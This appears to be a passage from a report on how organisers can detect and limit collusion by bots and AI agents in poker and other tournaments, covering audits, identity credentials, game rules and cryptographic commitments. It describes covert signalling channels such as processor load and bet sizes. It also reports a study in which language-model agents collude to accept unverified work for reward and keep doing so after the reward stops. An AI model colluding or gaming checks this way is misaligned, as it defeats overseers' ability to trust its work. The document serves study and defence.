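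Payment tracing can still help. According to Mediafax, the poker site GGPoker said it had linked suspect funds in the hacking case to an account at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had passed information to the authorities. The case involved stolen information rather than collusion, but an investigator could trace an operator's winnings in the same way.

Players whose winnings go to the same person may still be controlled by different people. Poker players often accept money from a backer in return for part of their winnings, and still make their own decisions. According to Longreads' *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024), BF Corp's founders began by staking their friends in exchange for a cut of the profits. An audit therefore has to establish who made the decisions as well as who received the money. The audit also exposes the financial relationships of honest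 players, including loans between friends and couples' joint bank accounts.

Hours of play are easier to check, since the site already has the login records. TechRadar's *How to profit from online poker bots* describes how a player known as Trebek found three accounts with nearly identical playing statistics. According to the article, the accounts also played more hours than anyone else on the site, and they logged in at the same time but sat at separate tables. This is good evidence that the accounts were linked, but bots at separate tables can't collude against the same outsider.

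A single match in login times is very weak evidence that two players share an operator. Suppose 1,000 honest players each start at a random minute during a four-hour evening. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 240 chance of starting in the same minute. About 2,080 pairs will match on any one evening, and about nine will match on two evenings running. The chance that at least one pair matches on three evenings running is about 4%.

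However, real players don't choose their starting times at random, because tournaments start at fixed times and people with similar jobs are free at similar hours. A regular schedule can still be a useful clue if it is unusual for the game. SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* analyses data that leaked from a bot ring in 2020 and covered 50 poker sites. Kadar, the chief executive of SEON, a fraud-detection company, reports that the bots ran from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and thinks people were supervising them as a job.

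An operator who knows about this check can start its bots at different times. Login records also show when honest players work, sleep and travel, so a site has reason to delete them once it no longer needs them.

These clues often depend on one another. Two sisters who live together may share a computer, a network address and a bank card, and play on the same evenings. An auditor who treated these as four independent signs of joint control would be counting one fact, that the sisters live together, four times.

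### Shared software and live checks

Two accounts that make almost the same choices in thousands of hands may be using the same program, but that is weak evidence of a shared operator if the program is on sale. Poker Academy's *WPT Global poker bot controversy 130 accounts new allegation* covers a dispute in which a player reported suspected bots to WPT Global, which eventually banned many of them. A site representative alleged that the makers of a tracking program had worked with Deeplay, BF Corp's successor. Even if that is true, one company could have supplied many separate customers.

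Mouse movements and reaction times help show whether a person or a program is playing. Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots* notes that PokerStars, a large poker site, credited click tracking in 2023 with helping to expose bots that played without a person. Bot makers respond by imitating people. The developer Matt Mazur, who ran his own bot on PokerStars for nearly two years, modelled its clicks on his own. According to Card Player, BF Corp hired programmers to produce believable mouse movements, chat messages and pauses.

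The organiser of a tournament that allows AI agents needs to know who can change each program. It can compare the submitted code and look for unusual details that two entrants are unlikely to have written independently, such as the same misspelt variable name. Many other similarities arise because entrants used the same public library or language model. Entrants who submit code risk exposing methods that took them years to develop.

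The organiser can interview the account holders. A nominee who has never played may be unable to explain a recent hand. The organiser can also ask several account holders to join separate, simultaneous video calls, which prevents one person from answering for all of them. This is a human version of Douceur's simultaneous test. If the players are AI agents, the organiser could ask each entrant to make a small change to their own program during the call.

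These checks can miss a shared operator or wrongly implicate honest players. An operator can coach its nominees or use employees who know the software well. An honest player may explain decisions badly, especially in a foreign language, or may have paid somebody else to write the program. Interviews are also the most intrusive step, because they take an honest player's time and may reveal their face, voice and home. It makes sense to reserve them for accounts that other evidence already links.

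Requiring a signed declaration is a cheaper option. In public procurement, Idowu and colleagues describe certificates in which firms attest that they have not consulted their competitors. The certificate can't prevent a secret agreement, but it makes later prosecution easier. A tournament could ask each entrant to name everyone who controls the agent or will receive part of the prize. If the entrant hides another operator, the organiser can penalise the false statement without having to prove collusion.

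### The QQPK accounts

In October 2026, an anonymous analyst who posts as MTT Database Review published a list of suspected bots at QQPK, a poker site that serves mostly Asian markets. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) relays the findings from the news site Deadspin.

The analyst collected 3.78 million tournament hands from a three-month period, or 24 million player-hands, counting each player in a hand once. The analyst attributed about 17.5 million of these player-hands (73%) to bots and estimated that there were around 12,000 bot accounts, publishing 11,469 names so that others could check the work. These figures are the analyst's own claims and have not been independently verified.

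If they are correct, an average hand had 6.3 players, of whom 4.6 were bots. An operator with many of these accounts could often have seated two or more of them at the same table.

To test the filters, the analyst applied them to a similarly sized set of PokerStars tournaments and found no matches. Much looser filters matched three players, who looked like ordinary amateurs. This suggests that the filters don't just pick out a common way of playing. The comparison is weaker evidence against the possibility that the filters pick out an unusual group of honest players found only at QQPK, and it doesn't show how many accounts each operator had.

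A separate investigation on the poker forum Two Plus Two examined about 4.18 million hands and flagged 2,587 accounts. The investigators said they were not claiming proof that the site itself was involved, and called for an independent security review.

QQPK has not denied that there were bots. It permanently banned 724 accounts for automated play and serious violations of its terms, promised $300,000 in remediation, and said it would publish a fuller report that repeated the analysis on its own server records. The number of bans is about 6% of the number of names on the analyst's list, but QQPK announced the bans three days before the list came out, so the difference doesn't show that the site examined the other accounts and cleared them.

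The reported evidence supports three possible accusations to very different degrees:

| Evidence | Automated play | Joint control | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters match thousands of accounts at QQPK and none at PokerStars | Strong, if others can reproduce it | Weak, because separate operators can buy the same program | None |
| Hundreds of flagged accounts have names built on identical templates | Weak | Moderate | None |
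| QQPK bans 724 accounts | Moderate | None | None |

The account names are the best sign of joint control, but a supplier that opened accounts in bulk and sold them to several operators would leave the same pattern. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need the site's payment and device records. Evidence of collusion would have to come from the play itself, but outside analysts usually see only the cards that players show at the end of a hand.

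Mullan reports that GGPoker, citing security, banned tracking software from running alongside its own program. The hacking case makes that reason plausible, but the ban means fewer people outside the company will be able to examine its games.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Poker audits try to work out who is behind an account after it has started to play. For AI agents, researchers have proposed attaching this information in advance. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up relevant information, including whom to contact if something goes wrong.

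An identifier helps enforce limits on joint control only if it can be traced to a responsible person or organisation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this link *identity binding*. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to create the link by extending existing website login systems.

In such a scheme, an identity provider first confirms who the user is. The user then signs a digital statement authorising an agent, which has its own identifier, to act within certain limits. When the agent enters a game, the organiser checks the signatures. If two agents present statements from the same user, the organiser can separate them or refuse one before play begins.

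The organiser can also ban the responsible party instead of the model, so that the ban still covers a renamed or slightly altered copy. This avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a different entity, for which Idowu and colleagues find no globally accepted standard.

By 2026, these proposals had not produced a common standard that a game organiser could adopt. Even a universal standard would depend on honest registration. An operator could register ten validly signed agents to ten nominees and control them all from one computer. On a poker site that allows only people, the operator could leave out the identifier and have an agent pose as the account holder.

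### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes digital credentials that prove their holder is a real person without revealing which person. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It first checks that the applicant exists and has not already received one, perhaps by inspecting a document in person or scanning part of the body.

The holder can use the credential to open an account without giving a name. One way to do this is to store a secret number in the credential and derive a different pseudonym from it for each site:

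Pseudonym = *f*(secret number, name of the site)

Here, *f* is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. A person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can refuse a second account. They get a different pseudonym on another site, and the sites can't match the two. A cryptographic proof shows that the secret belongs to a valid credential without revealing the secret.

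This would avoid much of the loss of privacy that comes with collecting passports. But sites couldn't compare pseudonyms, so they couldn't work together to follow an operator. That would hinder investigators, since the bot ring in the 2020 leak used 50 sites. And if a site accepts credentials from three issuers that don't compare their records, one person may be able to open three accounts.

Systems with some of these features already exist. World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, uses iris scans to limit each person to one credential. A European Union law adopted in 2024 requires member states to offer, by the end of 2026, digital identity wallets that let people prove facts such as their age without showing a whole document. The wallets are a broader form of digital identity, so a site would still need a way to stop one person from using two wallets to open two accounts.

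Neither system can stop an operator that recruits people. An operator that wants 20 seats can find 20 people who each obtain a genuine credential and let its programs use their accounts. The issuer has made no mistake, because each credential belongs to a different person. A site needs an authority to tell people apart, as Douceur argued, but that authority can't guarantee that they act independently.

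Recruiting account holders can be cheap compared with the winnings. The ring in the 2020 leak earned $3 million in winnings and $675,000 in refunds of site fees over 60,000 sessions, according to SEON. That is about $61 per session. At that rate, an operator that paid $500 for an account would recover the money after nine sessions, ignoring its other costs.

A site could require a fresh iris scan or video call before every session, so the recruits would have to be available whenever their accounts played. This would make casual account rental less attractive. But an operator with 20 employees could have each of them pass the check and then hand the game over to the software. Honest players would also have to pass the check every time they wanted to play.

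A limit of one credential per person still makes bans harder to evade. To replace 724 banned accounts, an operator has to recruit 724 more people, whereas with free, unlimited accounts it could just open 724 new ones. Each recruit also learns something about the scheme and could report it or keep the money in the account. An organiser can therefore offer recruits a reward for reporting the operator.

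## Rules that keep agents independent

An organiser who can't be sure who controls each seat can still design the game so that an operator gains little from controlling several. An *independence constraint* is a rule or technical barrier that keeps each agent from acting on the others' information, plans or interests. Full independence has four requirements, and a rule that meets only one of them often still allows collusion.

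| Requirement | Rule that enforces it | Collusion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate information | The organiser runs each agent on its own machine and passes on only public moves | Partners signal through their moves |
| No shared randomness or plan | The organiser supplies each agent's random numbers | Partners play fixed roles, or work out a common number from public events |
| No knowledge of who the partner is | Random seating under new aliases | Partners recognise each other by code words |
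| No shared interest in the result | One entry per operator, or prizes that don't reward sacrifice | The operator enters more seats through nominees |

### Separate information

Organisers can enforce separate information only if they run the agents themselves. Even then, two programs with no network connection between them can communicate if they share a machine. Murdoch and Zieliński describe how one program can signal by keeping the processor busy, which its partner can detect as a slowdown. Running the programs on separate machines prevents this. To stop agents from signalling through the delay before a move, the organiser can release every move after a fixed time that is longer than the time limit for a move. Organisers who slow a contest down for spectators may do this by accident.

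Moves can still carry information, and some rules let them carry a lot. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains that no-limit hold'em normally allows any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, although a $201 bet is hardly different from a $200 one. A program that wants to bet about $1,000 can therefore choose any of the 37 amounts from $1,000 to $1,036 without changing its play much. Two such bets have 1,369 possible combinations (37 × 37), enough to tell a partner exactly which of the 1,326 possible hands the program holds.

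An organiser can limit how much information agents pass through bet sizes by allowing only a few sizes. Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 sizes at any decision. With 14 sizes, one bet carries at most 3.8 bits, and a program has to change its play noticeably to send that much.

### Shared randomness and fixed roles

To prevent shared randomness, an organiser can give each program its own random numbers and block access to the clock. But an operator who writes both programs can put the same secret formula in each and apply it to something both can see, such as the cards on the board. Both programs then get the same number, which outsiders can't predict. To stop this, the organiser would have to find the formula in the code.

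Even a perfect ban would help only in some games. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a simple game in which three players each choose "one" or "two" at the same time.

In "odd man out", a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three match, nobody pays. Two partners with a shared coin can always match each other, so the outsider differs from them half the time and loses 1 point per round on average. A ban on shared randomness would force the partners to randomise independently, and they could then no longer guarantee any profit.

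In "odd man in", the two players who make the same choice each give 1 point to the third. One partner can always choose "one" and the other always "two". The outsider has to match one of them, so it loses 1 point every round, even if it knows the plan. Banning random numbers doesn't prevent this, because the partners don't use any.

Buck and colleagues also analyse a version of odd man in with three choices, in which nobody pays if all three players choose differently. Partners with shared randomness pick two different moves at random, so the outsider matches one of them two-thirds of the time and loses 2/3 of a point on average. Without shared randomness, one partner can always play rock while the other tosses a coin to choose between paper and scissors. The outsider then loses 1 point per round if it plays rock and 1/2 on average if it plays anything else. The partners can't guarantee more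 than 1/2 without shared randomness, so banning it removes a quarter of their guaranteed gain in this game.

Buck and colleagues prove that partners who randomise independently can't guarantee a profit in an idealised form of three-player guts poker, where everyone decides at the same time whether to stay in. They may still profit from an outsider who doesn't suspect them.

### Random and anonymous seating

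Random seating makes it harder for an operator to get its programs to the same table, but it works less well the more programs the operator enters. Suppose a poker tournament has 600 players, with six at a table. If an operator enters two programs, there is a 0.8% chance that they share a table. If it enters 20, each program has about a 15% chance of sitting with at least one of the others.

Hiding the players' names should prevent the programs from detecting whether a partner is present, but only if the organiser also keeps each program's information separate. On an ordinary poker site, the operator can see that two of its programs are being shown the same community cards, and so knows they are at the same table whatever names they use.

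Anonymity also disadvantages honest players, because they can't use what they have learned about an opponent. Brown and Sandholm compromised in one of their experiments with human professionals by giving each participant an alias that stayed the same throughout. The players didn't know who their opponents were, but they could track each alias's habits. An operator could use constant aliases to find its own programs once it learned which alias each one had. A new alias for every table would prevent this, but honest players would then be unable to study an opponent beyond one sitting.

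Random seating can't keep colluding programs apart in a league where every program plays every other. Anonymity still helps there because it forces the colluding programs to use some of their moves as a signal to recognize each other.

### Five copies of Pluribus

In tests of the poker program Pluribus, one operator ran several agents that played independently. Brown and Sandholm had two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each play 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program. Each received $2,000 for taking part, and the one who did better received another $2,000.

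Over the 10,000 hands, Pluribus beat the humans by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. If the big blind is $100, that is $3.20 per hand. This figure is already corrected for some of the luck. If Pluribus had no advantage, a result this good would occur about 1.4% of the time. Elias lost an average of 40 thousandths per hand and Ferguson lost 25, though Ferguson's loss by itself wasn't statistically significant.

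Brown and Sandholm argue that the copies of Pluribus could not intentionally collude because Pluribus doesn't adapt its strategy to its opponents and has no information about who they are. A copy therefore could not favor another copy over the human. Pluribus also learned to play by searching for the actions with the best results for the player taking them, so its training didn't reward losing chips to a partner.

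This argument about Pluribus is convincing, but it relies on knowing how the program works. An organiser who sees only the moves can't tell whether a program recognises copies of itself. The organiser would have to inspect and run the program, or trust the operator.

### Can identical strategies still disadvantage the human?

Five copies of Pluribus that don't collude might still put a human at a disadvantage just by playing alike. An argument in *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* limits this disadvantage. If all the players in a symmetric zero-sum game use the same strategy, each averages zero, because the rules treat them alike and their winnings add up to zero. A human who played exactly like Pluribus would therefore break even on average against the five copies, as long as the players took turns in every position.

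A human who plays differently has no such protection. *Securing Equal Share* illustrates this with a vote in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If they don't all agree, the two in the majority each get half a point and the one in the minority loses 1. Suppose two copies of a program always choose 1. A human who always chooses 0 loses 1 point every round, and one who tosses a coin loses half a point on average. The human loses only because the copies settled on 1. All three players choosing 0 would also be an equilibrium, so 0 is not a worse choice in itself.

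A program that learns by playing against itself, as Pluribus did, could settle on either number in this game. So part of Pluribus's advantage over Elias and Ferguson might have come from its five copies sharing habits that the human didn't have. The experiment can't rule this out, because neither man played the same number of hands against five different programs of equal strength.

Brown and Sandholm's other experiment suggests that skill was the larger factor. One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, drawn each day from a group of 13. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. No other copies were at the table, so Pluribus couldn't have benefited from playing alongside them.

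Identical opponents are also easier for an outsider to handle. *Securing Equal Share* proves that a player who studies its opponents can get approximately an equal share if those opponents all use the same strategy and change it slowly enough. In the voting example, the outsider learns after one round that the copies choose 1. If the opponents use different strategies, the outsider cannot get its share in some games, such as odd man in, even when those strategies never change and the opponents share no randomness.

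An organiser who lets one operator fill several seats could therefore require the same program in each seat. But a program that reads its seat number can still play a different strategy in each one. In odd man in, the partners can collude just by choosing "one" in seat 2 and "two" in seat 3. The organiser would also have to withhold the seat number, but in poker a program can work it out from the betting order.

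### One entry, or twenty

Limiting each operator to one entry means that no operator has a second agent that could help the first one win. The rule can inconvenience honest researchers who want to compare several versions of a program, but the organiser can let them test as many versions as they like before the contest and then choose one to enter. How well the rule works depends on how well the organiser checks who owns each entry, and it doesn't prevent cooperation between separate owners.

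A cap on entries is a weaker rule, and its effect depends on whom it applies to and how many others enter. The Cambridge Connect-4 contest capped entries per person, and three colleagues got round the cap by pooling theirs. The rules let entrants use somebody else's algorithm but not their code. The three therefore each wrote the programs independently, in different programming languages, so a search for copied code would probably have missed the connection.

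The 2005 prisoner's dilemma event introduced a cap of 20 entries per institution, but a team still won the noisy tournament. By the earlier arithmetic, a leader that averages 2.5 points per round, compared with 3 for the best outsider, needs helpers to make up about 11% of the field. With 20 entries, a leader can have 19 helpers, which is 11.5% of a field of 165 programs. A cap on each operator's share of the field would be safer than a fixed number, because a fixed number is a larger share when the field is smaller.

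The cap may also have come too late to discourage teams. According to Rogers and colleagues, many more researchers entered teams in 2005 after seeing the 2004 results, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places in the noise-free tournament.

### Keeping partners apart

If organisers know which entries belong together, they can keep them out of the same match. This is a strong remedy in cash games, because programs at separate tables can't work together against the same opponent. But in a poker tournament, the organiser has to merge tables as players drop out, and the last few players must all meet. If an operator has 20 of 600 seats and its programs are average players, two or more of them reach the last six in about 1.5% of tournaments. The rate is higher for stronger programs.

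In a league, separation stops helpers from losing to their leader, but they can still harm its rivals. Take the prisoner's dilemma example again, in which the best outsider averages 3 points against ordinary opponents and gets only 1 from a helper. If the leader plays no games against its helpers and the organiser ranks programs by their average, the leader keeps its 2.5. When helpers make up a share *s* of the outsider's opponents, its average is:

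Outsider's average = 3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 3 − 2*s*

This drops below 2.5 once *s* is above 25%. The operator can therefore still win under separation, but it needs more than twice the share of the field that it would need if the leader could exploit its helpers.

Separation doesn't stop sacrifices in a knockout either. In the earlier example with four players, Alice helped Bob to win without ever playing him.

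### Prizes that reward sacrifice

When only the winner gets a prize, an operator loses nothing by sacrificing its other agents to help one win. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) studies a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which the winner collects all the agents' points, a rule meant to entice them to collude.

Paying entrants for each point can remove the incentive to sacrifice one agent for another. In the Connect-4 league, two partners who draw get 1 point each, while a deliberate loss gives one of them 2 and the other none. The operator's total is the same either way, so the sacrifice gains nothing unless the prize depends on rank. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sacrifice lowers the operator's total, because two partners who cooperate get 6 points between them per round, compared with 5 if one exploits the other.

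Each chip in a poker cash game is worth money, but partners can still profit by sharing cards or trapping an outsider between their raises. Rewarding agents by points therefore deters soft play and deliberate losses better than it deters attacks on outsiders.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Language-model agents that remember earlier games may keep colluding after the organiser changes the prizes. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this in a cooperative task with no outsiders, so the result is only indirect evidence about games. Two agents checked each other's work and were allowed to accept it only after seeing the complete record. The record was always too large for their message channel, so accepting always broke the rule, but it usually earned a reward. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

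Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and continued from that point under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
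| Reward continues, but each unverified acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one of the two agents with a fresh copy worked only while there was no reward. Without the reward, the new agent never accepted unverified work, although its partner often did. With the reward still in place, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When the new agent ran on a different model, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

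These results suggest that moving agents between tables or changing the prizes mid-season may not be enough in a tournament if the agents keep their memories. The organiser should also clear the agents' memories before each game. This removes habits the agents picked up during play, but not a plan the operator has written into the prompt or the software.

### Formats that eliminate the weakest

Helpers who lose on purpose should finish near the bottom, so several researchers have proposed formats that eliminate low scorers. Rogers and colleagues tested three of them in their noisy prisoner's dilemma simulations. All three repeat the league many times:

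- In the *ecological* format, successful programs get more copies in the next league, until copies of one program fill every place.
- In *remove worst overall*, the program with the lowest total over all the leagues so far drops out, until one is left.
- In *remove worst*, the program with the lowest score in the latest league drops out.

The table gives the share of 500 simulated tournaments that a member of the team won. There were 18 outsiders in each.

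| Format | Team of 2 | Team of 3 | Team of 4 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single league | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Ecological | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Remove worst overall | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove worst | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

Removing the worst overall player made collusion more effective. Teams of three or more won every time, because helpers in the noisy game finish above most outsiders. Each elimination therefore tended to remove an outsider, so the team made up a growing share of the remaining programs.

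Rogers and colleagues attribute the apparent advantage of the remove-worst format to chance. It cut the success of a team of five from 96% to 55%, but a single league's results determine who drops out, so a good program can be eliminated early through bad luck. When the researchers repeated the leagues to average out the luck, the team became more effective in all three formats. Even without the repeats, 55% is a lot for five programs out of 23, since the next most successful program won only 20% of the remove-worst tournaments.

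Earlier researchers had found all three formats moderately effective in games without noise, where programs that sacrifice themselves do score badly. An organiser therefore has to know how helpers are likely to rank before choosing a format to eliminate them.

Murdoch and Zieliński tried a different kind of elimination on the results of the Connect-4 contest, based on the single transferable vote, an election system that removes the weakest candidates in stages. Their method ranks the programs, removes the lowest scorers and deletes the points other programs earned against them. It then repeats this with the remaining programs until it can't remove any more.

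Deleting the points cancels what the helpers gave their leader. The count removed all the Chickens, the programs that had lost to the group's Foxes on purpose. The two Foxes and all seven strong outsiders remained, and they tied because they draw with one another.

A tie fairly reflects these programs' ability at Connect-4, but a contest with one prize needs a winner. If the organisers had broken this tie by processor time, as in the original knockout stage, the group's fast Foxes could have won again. Murdoch and Zieliński also warn that helpers can influence the order in which programs drop out, so they don't claim the count is safe from manipulation.

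### Making extra names worthless

Organisers can also try to design a contest in which an operator gains nothing by entering under several names. This property is called *false-name-proofness*. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues analysed it in 2004 for internet auctions, where bidders can easily open extra accounts.

Suppose an auction sells two items. Ann will pay $100 for the pair and Ben $80, and neither wants just one item. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value and charges each winner the loss they cause the other bidders. If everyone bids honestly, Ann wins and pays $80, because Ben loses a pair that was worth $80 to him.

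Ben can do better by bidding under two false names, offering $80 for only the first item under one and $80 for only the second under the other. The bids total $160, so they beat Ann's. Without the first bid, the best result for the other bidders would be Ann's $100, but with it they get $80, the amount of the second bid. Ben therefore pays the $20 difference for the first item and, by the same calculation, $20 for the second. He gets a pair worth $80 to him for $40.

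The auctioneer can prevent this by selling the items only as a pair, to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Extra names can then only raise the price. But when two people want one item each, this rule can give both items to someone who values them less. If Cas would pay $90 for the first and Dee $90 for the second, the pair still goes to Ann, who values it at $100, even though Cas and Dee together value it at $180. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of several items can always give them to the people who value them most.

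In most tournaments, an operator gains by entering more programs, even if every program plays honestly. If 100 equally good entrants compete for one prize, each has a 1% chance of winning. An entrant who adds nine more programs has 10 of 109 places, and a 9.2% chance. An entry fee can cancel this advantage. If each place costs $10 and the fees make up the prize, ten places cost $100 and win $100 on average. But if the ten programs collude, the extra places are worth more than the fee.

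An organiser could remove that gain too by having every entrant play only against the organiser's own reference programs. Entrants could then neither lose to a partner nor harm an outsider. If the organiser also pays a set amount for each point and charges a matching entry fee, extra entries bring no advantage to an average player. However, the contest would no longer measure how well the entrants play against one another, which is usually the reason for holding it.

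Election theory gives some reason to doubt that a tournament format can be both fair and fully collusion-resistant. Murdoch and Zieliński cite a theorem that, under certain assumptions, candidates can manipulate any election by choosing whether to stand, unless a single voter decides the result. Entering a helper in a tournament is similar. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because its assumptions about voters don't fit a league, so whether such a format is possible depends on how one defines "fair" and "collusion-resistant".

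### Changing the game for agents that learn

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of collusion for games that unfold over time and in which players see only part of the situation, as in poker. It reports theoretical and experimental support for three changes to the game meant to keep agents from learning to collude. These changes may not stop an operator who programs the collusion directly.

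*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives a clearer example of a remedy that depends on the agents having separate owners. It concerns agents that keep prices high because each has learned to retaliate when another undercuts it. The intervention is meant to keep their learning from settling on this pattern of cooperation and punishment. If it works and their learning settles on something else, the third party harmed by the collusion should do at least as well as under ordinary competition.

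Two agents run by one operator can collude without the threat of punishment, so removing that threat wouldn't stop them. Removing it could still help an organiser when separately owned agents have gradually settled into a truce over a long series of games.

### Bridge, where partners may signal

Unlike most of these rules, the rules of bridge let two players share an interest and a plan, but restrict how they communicate. During the auction that opens each deal, partners may describe their cards to each other, but only through their bids. Tournaments set up physical barriers to stop them from signalling by the way they hold or place a card.

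The partners must also disclose what their bids mean. If an opponent asks about a bid, the bidder's partner has to answer truthfully. An organiser of AI games could copy this by letting an operator declare two seats as a team, allowing them a fixed set of signals and publishing what each signal means. Other players would then know that the two seats were a team and could use the information in their signals.

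Disclosure doesn't give opponents the same information as partners, though. Murdoch and Zieliński point out that partners can legally use what they know about each other's cards as a secret key. Suppose a pair's earlier bids have shown that they hold all four aces between them. Each partner can tell from their own hand who has the ace of spades, but the opponents can't. The pair could then agree that a certain bid shows strong hearts if the bidder has that ace, and strong diamonds otherwise. An opponent who asks gets a complete and truthful explanation of the rule, but still doesn't know which suit the bidder is strong in. To prevent this, the organiser would have to ban signals whose meaning depends on hidden cards, and check the bids against the hands after play.

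## Cryptographic commitments and what they leave open

An operator that runs its own agents can submit one program for inspection and play with another. A *commitment* addresses this problem. It is a cryptographic record that fixes a value while keeping it hidden, and lets anyone check that the value the owner later reveals is the same one.

### How a hash commitment works

Most simple commitments use a *hash function* such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number called its hash. The same file always has the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing.

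Suppose Ann wants to commit to a message *m*, such as a poker hand or a program:

1. She picks a long random number *r*.
2. She calculates the hash of *r* followed by *m* and publishes only the result, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*).
3. Later she reveals *r* and *m*. Anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with *c*.

The commitment is *binding* because Ann can't find a different message and random number that give the same hash. It is *hiding* because *c* doesn't help anyone else work out *m*.

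Without the random number *r*, a commitment to a poker hand would not hide the hand, because an opponent could hash all 1,326 hold'em hands in a fraction of a second and see which result matched. If *r* has 128 bits, the opponent would have to try 2¹²⁸ values of *r* for each hand. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all for one hand would take about 10¹⁹ years. A commitment to a program needs the random number too, because a rival could otherwise hash a few popular open-weight models to find out which one an entrant uses.

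### Dealing cards without a dealer

A related technique lets players deal cards to one another without trusting anyone. *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) proves that two people cannot play a fair game of poker over the telephone if they have unlimited computing power, then gives a method that works if they cannot feasibly break the encryption.

The proof uses a deck of three cards, from which Ann and Ben get one each. The messages they exchange during the deal determine which cards Ann could hold. If only one card is possible, Ben can work out what she has. If all three are possible, Ben can't safely hold any card, because Ann might have the same one. So there must be exactly two cards that Ann could hold and, by the same argument, exactly two that Ben could hold. But any two pairs from a deck of three share at least one card, so both players could end up with the same card.

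The method gets round this because the messages do determine each player's cards, but working them out would mean breaking the encryption, which would take far too long. It works like this:

1. Ben encrypts each of the 52 cards with his secret key, shuffles them and sends them to Ann.
2. Ann picks five at random and returns them. Ben decrypts them to see his hand.
3. Ann picks five others, encrypts them again with her own key and sends them to Ben.
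4. Ben removes his encryption and returns them. Ann removes hers and sees her hand.
5. After the game, both reveal their keys, so that each can check the whole deal.

Ben can remove his encryption while Ann's is still in place, like someone taking one of two padlocks off a box. Shamir and colleagues suggest a simple calculation that allows this. The players agree on a large prime number *n*, and a player with key *K* encrypts card *M* as the remainder when *M*^*K* is divided by *n*.

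For example, let *n* be 23, Ben's key 5, Ann's key 3 and the card number 2. Ben's encryption turns 2 into 9, because 2⁵ = 32 = 23 + 9. Ann's then turns 9 into 16. If Ann had gone first, the card would have become 8 and then 16 as well. Since the order doesn't matter, Ben can remove his encryption from 16 to leave 8, which Ann can decrypt to 2.

This calculation leaks some information even when *n* is large. Fortune and Merritt's *Poker Protocols* (1985) explains that about half of all numbers are remainders of squares, and that encryption never changes whether a card's number is one of them. Ann can therefore learn roughly one bit about each encrypted card. Coppersmith's *Cheating at Mental Poker* describes two more ways to cheat if players implement the scheme carelessly.

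### What the encrypted deck can't protect

With three or more players, a poorly designed dealing protocol can help colluders more than an ordinary card table would. Fortune and Merritt describe an earlier protocol in which any two players who pool their information can work out every hand. Crépeau set out to limit such damage in *A Secure Poker Protocol that Minimizes the Effect of Player Coalitions*.

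In Fortune and Merritt's protocol, colluders learn only each other's cards. A trusted helper scrambles the deck before play and then leaves. When a player draws a card, every other player publicly removes one layer of scrambling, and the player who drew it removes the last layer in private. Colluders can't read an honest player's card because they can't remove that player's layer. All players commit to their secret numbers at the start and reveal them at the end, so anyone can check that they used the numbers they committed to.

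An encrypted deck stops a player from choosing good cards or looking at the hand of a player outside the collusion, but it can't stop two agents run by one operator from sharing their own cards. No method of dealing can prevent this, because each agent must be able to read its cards and can then tell the other what they are. Checking the deal by revealing all the keys also exposes folded hands that honest players would rather keep secret.

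### Committing to a program

If all players committed to a complete strategy before the deal, a trusted computer could play the game for them, and nobody could react to a partner's hidden cards. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) rejects this idea as infeasible because writing down a complete poker strategy would take more symbols than there are particles in the universe. But an AI agent's program is a compact description of its strategy, so the operator can commit to the program.

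The following procedure illustrates how a tournament could use such commitments. It combines standard techniques and is not a published protocol.

1. Before the organiser draws seats, the operator sends a commitment for each agent. It covers the program, the model weights, the prompt, all settings and a secret random number.
2. The organiser draws the seats and sends each agent another random number. The program combines the two numbers into a *seed*, which determines all its random choices.
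3. During play, the organiser records every action and what each seat was allowed to see at the time, namely its own cards, the board and the public bets.
4. After play, the operator reveals the committed files to an auditor. The auditor checks the hashes, reruns decisions from the recorded observations, and compares the results with the recorded actions.

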